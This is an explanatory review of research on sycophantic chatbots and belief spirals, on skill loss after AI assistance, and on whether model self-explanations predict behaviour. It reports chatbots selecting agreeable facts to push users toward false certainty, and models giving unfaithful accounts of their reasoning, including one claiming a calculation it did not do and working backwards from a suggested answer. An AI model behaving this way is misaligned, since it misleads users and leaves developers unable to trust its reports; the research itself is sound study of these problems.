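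Agreement is especially misleading when the user treats it as independent evidence. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a supplement improves sleep, when in fact it doesn't. She assumes that the chatbot picks facts without regard to her opinion, and that a fact favours the supplement 60% of the time if it works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each favourable fact multiplies her odds that the supplement works by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

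She mentions that she thinks it works, and the chatbot gives her a favourable fact. Her odds rise from 1 to 1.5, which is a credence of 0.60. She repeats her view and gets another favourable fact, which brings her odds to 2.25. After a third, they are 3.375, a credence of 0.77. The table compares this with two other conversations:

| Conversation | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
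| She says it works, and the chatbot always agrees | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| She says it doesn't work, and the chatbot always agrees | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| The chatbot picks facts impartially (average) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The first two rows differ only in what the user said. If half of users say one thing and half say the opposite, their average credence stays at 0.50, but they become more certain and their Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.32. With the impartial chatbot, the score improves to 0.22. The user calculates correctly at every step, and her only mistake is to assume that the chatbot would have chosen the same facts if she had said the opposite.

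In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a general result of this kind. Users state each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it, and the chatbot then produces examples as if that hypothesis were true. Averaged over users, the examples match what users already expected, so average belief doesn't change. But an individual who keeps receiving examples that fit one hypothesis grows increasingly certain of it. The proof assumes that users treat the examples as a fair sample of the world, but it doesn't require any wishful thinking.

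### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Most people guess something too narrow, such as "increases by two", when the rule here was simply that all three numbers are even. The researchers had 557 people play with GPT-5.1. Over three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right. The researchers varied how the AI chose the next sequence, which always obeyed the true rule:

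| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

When GPT-5.1 had no instructions on how to choose sequences, people became more confident in their guesses, and very few found the rule. With random sequences, people found the rule five times as often, and most of those who didn't had good reason to lose confidence. More people dropped out of the random group, but even if all the dropouts had failed, the group's success rate would still have been about 25%.

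Some of the other contrasts are weaker. The difference between fitting and contradicting the guess (8.4% against 14.1%) was not significant. Batista and Griffiths conclude from an equivalence test that the default chatbot was as bad as the one told to fit the guess, but the test's margin for success rates was 11.9 percentage points, too wide to show much when the default rate was only 5.9%.

Contradicting people worked only about half as well as ignoring their guesses. This suggests that users need evidence that doesn't depend on their opinion, which an AI that automatically disagrees wouldn't provide. In a fifth version, the AI had instructions to praise participants warmly but none on how to choose sequences. The success rate was 11.8%, so flattery alone doesn't explain the default chatbot's poor result. GPT-5.1 may have chosen sequences like 8-10-12 to please the user, or because they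 are a natural continuation of 2-4-6. The puzzle was abstract and had low stakes, so people may respond differently when a chatbot supports a political or personal belief.

### Simulated spirals

Longer conversations could raise a user's confidence much further. In the supplement example, 12 rounds of unbroken agreement would bring it above 99%. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) relate this to real cases in which people became certain of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. One campaign group has documented almost 300 such cases. The researchers simulated the users in their study, so their results can't show how often this happens to real people.

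In each round of the simulation, the user voices an opinion and the chatbot has two relevant facts. The chatbot replies either impartially, reporting one of the facts at random, or sycophantically, reporting whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it is false. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies and simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each setting. They counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of something false.

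An impartial chatbot almost never misled users. Chatbots misled users significantly more often when only 10% of their replies were sycophantic, and did so in half of the conversations when all of them were. Chatbots that invented facts at random also misled users, but less often than sycophantic ones, because their errors did not build on the user's earlier opinions.

The researchers then tested two remedies. The first was a chatbot that reported only true facts but still chose the more agreeable one. Spirals became rarer but did not disappear. In the supplement example, each true fact has a 40% chance of favouring the useless supplement, so the chance that at least one of two does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. The chatbot can therefore usually support the false view without lying. Honesty still helps because the chatbot can support the true view more often, 84% of the time.

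The second remedy was to tell users that the chatbot might be sycophantic. These users estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies and discounted the replies accordingly. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, users noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the replies, so they avoided false certainty but learned little about the question.

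If such a user starts out 50% confident in a false claim and understands how the chatbot works, probability theory implies that at most about one conversation in a hundred will bring her to 99% confidence, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues rightly point out that even a small rate matters when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

Combining the remedies did not eliminate spirals either. For users who knew about sycophancy, the chatbot that only chose which true facts to present was more dangerous than the one that made up false ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

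The simulations by Chandra and colleagues show that careful reasoning isn't enough if the user has no independent evidence. But they go too far in describing their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, because the simulated user has no other source of information and never stops asking. A real person could talk to a friend or read a book, and a stubborn person who ignored the chatbot completely would never spiral. Participants in the photograph experiment by Kovach and colleagues also changed their beliefs much less than Bayes' rule prescribes when they were unsure.

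### What the remedies cost

A warning can make people reject false answers, but it may also make them reject true ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 90% of each. She ends up with 72 true beliefs and 18 false ones. If a general warning makes her accept only 70% of each, she ends up with 56 true beliefs and 14 false ones, which is four fewer false beliefs but also 16 fewer true ones.

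Now suppose the chatbot instead marks 20 answers as doubtful, ten of which are wrong, and the user rejects all 20 but accepts 90% of the rest. She then has 63 true beliefs and nine false ones. She avoids nine errors and loses nine good answers, which is a much better trade-off. This result depends on the chatbot marking wrong answers as doubtful more often than right ones.

Real statements of uncertainty have had mixed results. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, and another in which such phrases made people more likely to check for themselves. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research in which hedging, like the general warning, made people less confident and less willing to accept answers without making them more accurate.

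Coloured highlighting has a similar problem. Li and Aral marked low-confidence passages of AI answers in orange and, for some readers, also marked high-confidence passages in green. Trust fell in both groups. Readers may have taken any mention of confidence as a reason for doubt. If so, a developer who reports confidence honestly would lose trust even for statements that deserve it.

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants bet on an AI's answers. After the AI had been confidently wrong, they bet less on it and became worse at judging when it was right. Both effects continued after the errors stopped. A chatbot that sounds sure of everything may therefore make its later, correct answers less useful.

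Checking the source works better, but it takes time. In the video experiment, people who watched the relevant part were only 5 to 9 points less accurate than those who had no AI, even when the assistant was deceptive. They chose to watch, so they may already have been more careful. Few users checked the assistant's answers. On short videos, 7.9% of users with the honest assistant asked it and then watched the relevant part, compared with 15.7% of those with the deceptive one. The assistant saved people about 10% of their time on short videos and 25% on longer ones, and a user who checked every answer would lose much of that saving.

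Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's advice. Danry and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on food choices in which participants had limited access to the AI's recommendations, so they had to reason for themselves. They relied on the AI significantly less but found the task more demanding, which could discourage people from choosing to use such a system.

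## Does what users learn remain when the AI is gone?

A child with a calculator can get every long division right without being able to divide. Likewise, when someone judges claims correctly with an AI's answer on the screen, their score is weak evidence of how well they could judge claims alone. Trattner notes that learning researchers have long distinguished performance during practice from learning, because the two don't always rise together. Easy practice, such as rereading a fact, can produce good scores on the day, but people can remember more later if they do the harder work of recalling it.

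To find out what people have learned, researchers need to test them without the AI. The result matters when people will face similar problems without the AI, or when they have to notice that the AI is wrong. It doesn't matter for every tool, since a calculator is useful even if people learn no arithmetic from it.

### Two ways to measure what the AI contributes

Trattner defines two quantities for tools that help people check claims. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) compares two kinds of practice by how well people later judge new claims without AI:

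*ETE = later unassisted score after one kind of practice − later unassisted score after another*

Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) concerns people who have all had the same practice, and measures how much the tool helps them at that moment:

*TRC = score with the tool − score without the tool*

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to practise checking claims with AI, to practise without it, or to do something unrelated. A week later, everyone judges new claims without AI. With invented numbers:

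| Practice | Correct a week later | ETE of AI practice against this group |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 62% | – |
| Without AI | 68% | −6 points |
| None | 60% | +2 points |

The company that makes the tool could truthfully advertise that people learn from it, even though they would learn more by doing the work themselves.

Neither figure shows that anyone lost skill, because the table has no starting scores. If everyone began at 58%, the AI users improved by 4 points. If everyone began at 66%, the AI users dropped 4 points, but people who didn't practice dropped 6, so the AI probably didn't cause the drop. Scores may have fallen because the later claims were harder.

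Suppose that, right after practice, the researchers switch the tool on for a random half of a new set of claims. The AI group gets 85% right with it and 65% without it, so the TRC is 20 points. A very good tool has a high TRC even if its users have learned a great deal, so the TRC, despite its name, doesn't measure dependence or damage. If a tool helps at the time but its users later perform practically the same as a comparison group, Trattner calls this "verification on loan". Researchers need an equivalence test to show that the groups perform practically the same.

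The random switching also matters, because without it the order of the tasks can affect accuracy. In a study that Trattner describes, one group judged four claims with an AI and then four without it, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2%. Tiredness may have caused some of that drop, and practice on the first four claims may have raised the later accuracy, so the drop is not a reliable estimate of the TRC.

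### Tests straight after practice

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some students solved practice problems with only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI.

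The safeguards largely removed this harm. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, GPT Tutor included input from teachers and gave students hints instead of answers. It differed from GPT Base in both respects, so the trial can't show which one mattered. Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as students without AI, but about the same in the exam.

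Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found losses among adults after sessions of about 15 minutes. In the first of three experiments, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so that typing "answer?" was enough. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. The other experiments followed a similar plan:

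| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could reach three by asking GPT-5. This rule excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. The second experiment selected people by a pretest without AI, and the gap between the groups was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first.

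In all three experiments, the difference in skipped problems is about half the difference in solved ones. Up to half of the loss may therefore come from people not trying rather than being unable to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. Participants also had little reason to persist, since their pay didn't depend on their answers. Students in a real exam might skip fewer problems.

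Participants in these experiments already knew some arithmetic, so the results provide little evidence about learning something from scratch. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 experienced programmers two tasks with Trio, a software library that none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

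The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. Because the study was small, the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger than any of these figures. The AI group learned less on average, and it was not significantly faster.

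The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to find errors. People need the same skill to notice when an AI's code is wrong.

Shen and Tamkin also found it difficult to keep participants from using AI during a test. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25%. They changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings in later studies. Without such checks, researchers running a remote study could easily mistake secret AI use for learning.

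All three research teams tested people soon after practice. The losses might disappear overnight, or they might partly last, as changes in political views did for a month after one conversation.

### Weeks and months of use

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news headlines with images were real or fake. They then discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot.

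Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 points on average. But on new items after the conversations, participants were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Accuracy at the start of each session, when participants had not used the chatbot for two weeks, fell by only 6.8 points, which was not significant (interval from −15.3 to +1.7). Rani and colleagues suggest that the sharper decline after the conversations partly reflects short-term dependence or tiredness.

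Everyone in this study used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group without it. Such a group might have become equally bored with judging news items and lost just as much accuracy. The study gives fairly good evidence that people didn't become much better at spotting fakes, but only weak evidence that the chatbot made them worse. Participants' own impressions were no guide to their accuracy, since about a quarter began sceptical and came to trust the chatbot as a teacher, while the group's overall accuracy didn't improve.

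Larger studies of long-term use also have difficulty isolating the effect of AI. Trattner cites a working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. It estimates that after students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI and adopted it at different times, so the estimate depends on the assumption that later adopters show what would have happened to earlier ones without AI.

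In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much-discussed study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI, some in the three months before their centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

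Chance alone can't easily explain this fall of 6 points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study compares two periods, and other things besides the doctors' experience with AI may have changed between them. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the time of year may have mattered. The study didn't track similar hospitals that had not yet introduced AI, which could have ruled out some of these explanations. It also didn't randomly assign some doctors to work without AI.

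### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

A later colonoscopy trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
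|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change among the less experienced doctors after allowing for differences between them. The average for the last phase makes it seem that these doctors kept more than half of their improvement, but some of them did very few examinations in that phase, and those who did the most had found growths more often from the start. If each doctor had kept their original rate, the average would have been about 36%.

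The Norwegian trial doesn't clearly contradict the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty interval for the change after AI includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The trial also had no control group, and all the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so if they improved over time for other reasons, that could have hidden a loss.

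Doctors who train with AI from the beginning may even do better unassisted than doctors who train without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 1,000 unassisted colonoscopies by each of six newly trained doctors. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the three who had trained without it. The AI-trained doctors also spent longer looking, perhaps because frequent alerts during training taught them to look carefully. The paper gives a narrow interval for the difference because it counts 6,000 patients, but only six doctors took part, so one or two unusually good doctors in the AI group could explain the result.

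In mathematics, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. This conflicts less with the Turkish trial than it may appear to, because students without AI in that trial still had their notes and textbook. The paper's title overstates the evidence, since the lack of a statistically significant difference between ChatGPT's help and human help doesn't show that they were equivalent.

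Trattner also cites two experiments that found no loss of skill. In one, AI helped people make a series of decisions while they had it, and the researchers detected neither a loss nor a gain in skill afterwards. In the other, people recommended exercises with an AI's advice. Those who read explanations comparing the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make did better on their own afterwards than those who read explanations of the AI's choice alone. Even experts can learn from an AI system, as strong chess players did by studying moves from the program AlphaZero.

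### What seems to decide the outcome

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI leaves people's later unassisted ability unchanged or reduced, and that the result depends heavily on how they interact with it. The most plausible explanation is that people learn the steps they carry out themselves. For example, a student who asks for a hint rather than the answer still has to solve the problem.

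Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings fit this explanation. They sorted the programmers who had AI by how they used it:

| Use of the AI | People | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
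| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the programmers without AI. But these groups were tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or skilled to begin with.

Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how much it can mislead to compare people by how they chose to use AI. People who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People who had AI but reported not using it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Both groups had practised without AI, so practice can't easily explain the 12-point difference. People who decline help are probably more able or more motivated, even though the groups had similar pretest scores. The same kind of difference could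 explain why people who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles that has a similar problem. People who asked for AI help did worse after it was gone, but this may partly be because people who found the puzzles difficult were more likely to ask. People also asked more often when help cost them less, which suggests that an interface can influence how much work people do themselves.

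The trial by Bastani and colleagues provides stronger evidence for hints, because it assigned students to GPT Tutor at random. But the hints mainly prevented harm and didn't produce better exam results than ordinary practice.

Another idea is to have users judge the evidence before they see the AI's verdict, so that they practise weighing evidence instead of just accepting a conclusion. The study that Trattner describes tested this with 552 US adults and ten practice claims. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims, with evidence available but no AI. People who had practised with the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the answer first. Their estimated odds of a correct judgement were 21% lower, with an interval from 38% lower to almost exactly equal. An equivalence test with a margin of 5 percentage points was inconclusive, so answer-first practice may be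 somewhat better, or there may be little difference.

This is only one study, and its AI was always right; evidence-first practice might help more when users have to catch an AI's mistakes. The two versions also differed in how much feedback people received and when they could revise their judgements, so the study can't isolate the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence and the answer. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that an interface teaches people more if it makes them do more work.

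Rani and colleagues looked for features of the conversations that helped people. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation but better on new ones afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). This fits the idea that harder practice teaches more. However, the researchers examined 21 types of conversational move, and with that many comparisons, at least one result this strong would be likely by chance. The chatbot may also have asked more questions of people who were already reasoning well.

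Outside experiments, the work people produce with AI doesn't show whether they used it to practise or to avoid practising. Yao argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers who used AI in these different ways can submit the same solution. Yao linked the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, to the entry lists of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with the competitions' qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding those who use it as a substitute. Yao didn't assign anyone to either way of using AI, so the records can't show how much skill people gained or lost from it. But they illustrate why an employer or school that sees only AI-assisted work would need an unassisted test to tell the two programmers apart.

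## What do developers learn from a model's account of itself?

Developers can test a model on thousands of cases, but users will bring it many more. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan applicant. A developer may want to know whether it would also turn down someone ten years older, or someone who earns the same income from two jobs. She could run those cases, but she may never think of the one that matters. An accurate account of how the model decides would cover cases that nobody has tried.

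A developer can ask a model for a self-explanation, which is the model's account in words of why it gave an answer. If she learns something from it about how the model behaves, she should be better able to predict what the model will do.

### The prediction test

To test this, researchers ask a model to answer a question and explain its answer. An observer, either a person or another language model, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a related question. The observer then reads the explanation and predicts again. Finally, the model answers the related question, and the researchers check both predictions against its answer.

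The observer's task is to predict the model's answer rather than solve the problem. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) tells observers that the AI's reasoning may differ from their own view of the correct answer. If a model habitually gets a certain type of question wrong, a good observer predicts the wrong answer the model will give.

The simulatability gain is the improvement between the two predictions:

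*gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it*

An observer who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

*normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the normalized gain is 30%. This means the explanation removed a net 30% of the observer's errors. A normalized gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative one means it misled the observer. The normalized figure is unstable when starting accuracy is high. At 95%, a chance difference of one point changes it by 20 percentage points.

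### What explanations add

Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. In most of them, the model had to make a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. The second question in each pair described another case from the same dataset, which differed from the first in at most two features. Five language models served as observers.

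Explanations helped the observers predict the behavior of all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. The benefit ranged from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. One of those dilemmas was the swerving car, in which GPT-5.2 didn't follow the principle it had stated. Claude Opus 4.5's explanation for that dilemma was similarly misleading.

In such cases all five observers read the explanation and predicted the wrong answer. This happened for 5.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's explanations, 7.7% of GPT-5.2's and 15.1% of those from Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model. Larger models in the Qwen family gave more useful explanations, but among the commercial models usefulness showed no clear trend with size.

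Some wrong predictions are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who knew each model's most likely answer to every question would achieve a normalized gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The gain from these models' explanations was only about 35%, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled observers more often if the second person had a different education or occupation, but hardly more often if that person's sex, race or age differed. These results don't support the suspicion that models hide socially unacceptable reasons. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they weighed the most relevant facts. Social bias may matter more in tasks where it affects more of the decisions.

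### Explanations by outsiders

An explanation could help an observer predict a model's answers even if the model had no special knowledge of itself. Someone who reads that a certain type of chest pain suggests heart disease learns something about medicine, which may help them predict the answers of any competent model. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

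Models' own explanations were more useful than those from outside models, even when the outside model was stronger. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from outside models. Across the five families, the advantage ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Part of this advantage may arise because many of these models write out reasoning before they answer and can draw on it when they explain themselves. But the Gemma 3 models don't do this and still had an advantage, although it was the smallest.

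Mayne and colleagues emphasise this advantage, but the outsiders' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The observers could therefore have gained most of it from any capable model that knew the question and the answer. A developer who finds a model's explanation helpful shouldn't assume that it helped because the model knows itself.

Using language models as observers causes another difficulty, because they can predict some of a program's errors without seeing an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the labels that simpler programs gave to texts, such as the occupation described in a short biography. The programs had labelled half of the test cases wrongly, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Observers that had seen neither explanations nor examples scored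 above 70% on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the programs' errors there, perhaps because the same texts were hard for both to classify.

Explanations then changed the observers' predictions only a little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method characterised dentists by words that count against the label, such as "Professor", and another by words such as "teeth". Observers scored 71.2% with either method. Poché and colleagues also hid the category names so that observers would need the explanations. The best explanation then simply revealed the hidden names and did not show how the program decides.

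Mayne and colleagues avoid the second problem because their observers always saw the model's first answer. They also subtract what the observers could predict without help. However, an observer that shares the model's habits, or pays little attention to the explanation, isn't a good substitute for a human developer.

### When people make the predictions

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth tested 28 people as well as language models. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the answer from a "robot", which was GPT-4. They predicted its answer to a follow-up question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then did both again after reading GPT-4's explanation.

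Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 in each round, which could plausibly be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, so they felt much more able to predict the model although they had hardly improved. No comparison group reconsidered the questions without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may come from considering each question a second time.

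The participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation helps when it contains a criterion that also applies to the follow-up question. GPT-4 had mentioned government programmes that provide free or reduced-price lunches to eligible pupils, and one participant used this to correctly predict its answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the next answer. One read a comparison between postal workers and people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

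The result also depended on how the researchers had made the follow-up questions:

| How the follow-up differed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption in the question | 36% | 40% |
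| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Each row covers only 100 predictions, so the small differences between the gains mean little, but the differences in difficulty are large. When a follow-up reversed an assumption, people did worse than a coin toss, and the explanation often didn't mention the condition that had changed. A researcher could conclude that people understand the model well or not at all, depending on how hard the questions are.

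Follow-up questions can also test the wrong knowledge. Mayne and colleagues cite an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. An observer who fully understands the model's method can still fail to predict its answer, because the explanation doesn't include the model's belief about the weight of a dollar bill.

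Explanations appeared to help language models far more than people. They raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model predicted better to begin with, so it had less to gain. Both could apparently decline to guess, so part of the improvement may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. Hong and Roth used an older model and different questions from Mayne and colleagues, so the two sets of results can't be used to measure exactly how much less people learn than language models do. But they do show that a gain for a language model is weak evidence of a gain for a person.

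### Predicting without knowing the cause

People can predict a model correctly from a false account of how it works. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One process estimated the sum while another, running in parallel, worked out its last digit exactly. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1.

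A developer who believed this would correctly predict Claude's answer to 47 + 38, because both methods give 85. She could pass the prediction test on thousands of sums. She would be more likely to mispredict Claude's mistakes, because she would expect errors mainly in sums that require carrying, while a rough estimate could also fail on others. The difference matters even more if she wants to repair a fault, since she would look for a carrying step that the model doesn't have.

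Claude's account was wrong in a more troubling way when the researchers asked for the cosine of a large number. It claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led there. When it explained how it found the square root of 0.64, however, they did find the intermediate step it described. Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, so a missing trace doesn't prove that no calculation took place.

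Such errors arise partly because text is sequential, while the computation behind it runs in parallel. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of √144. A model might simultaneously remember that 12 × 12 is 144, carry out a procedure for square roots and recognise similar problems from its training. A written explanation will probably mention only one of these, and a reader would assume it was complete.

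Another reason is that a model produces the explanation in a separate computation, usually after it has answered. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this second computation may not use the information that led to the answer. The model may construct a plausible reason from the answer alone, as an outsider would. If a patient's age changes the model's diagnosis and the explanation leaves age out, the model may have ignored age when producing the explanation, or used it without mentioning it. The transcript is the same in both cases, so researchers would have to examine the model's internal processing to tell which happened.

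Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness to the model's computation, its plausibility to readers, and its utility for what they want to do. Mayne and colleagues treat the prediction test as a measure of faithfulness, while Hong and Roth say that explanations can improve predictions without being faithful. The addition example supports Hong and Roth. The test directly measures one kind of utility. Better predictions are some evidence that the explanation mentions the right criteria, but they don't show that the model applies those criteria as described.

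### Can models observe themselves?

You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing about one's own states that others don't have. A model with privileged access to its own processing could give developers information they couldn't get by studying its answers.

Some experiments suggest that models have a little information about themselves that a record of their behaviour doesn't contain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model that they had trained on the first model's behaviour. Since the second model had the same record to learn from, the first seems to have used something else.

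Other apparent successes at self-observation have simpler explanations. One is a model reporting its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its next word. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, when researchers asked a model to write a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. It was apparently judging by the style of the sentence, as any reader could.

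In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, tried to rule out such clues by changing a model's internal state directly. Lindsey recorded the numbers Claude computed internally while processing text in capital letters, then subtracted those for ordinary text. Lindsey used the difference to represent the concept "all caps", added it to Claude's internal state during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether Claude noticed an injected thought.

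In the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed an injected concept and named it correctly about 20% of the time. In the all-caps example, Claude reported something unusual before the concept could have affected its text, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude may have invented other details in the same reports, such as its description of the thought as "overly intense". Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable", and the setting is unlike any in ordinary use.

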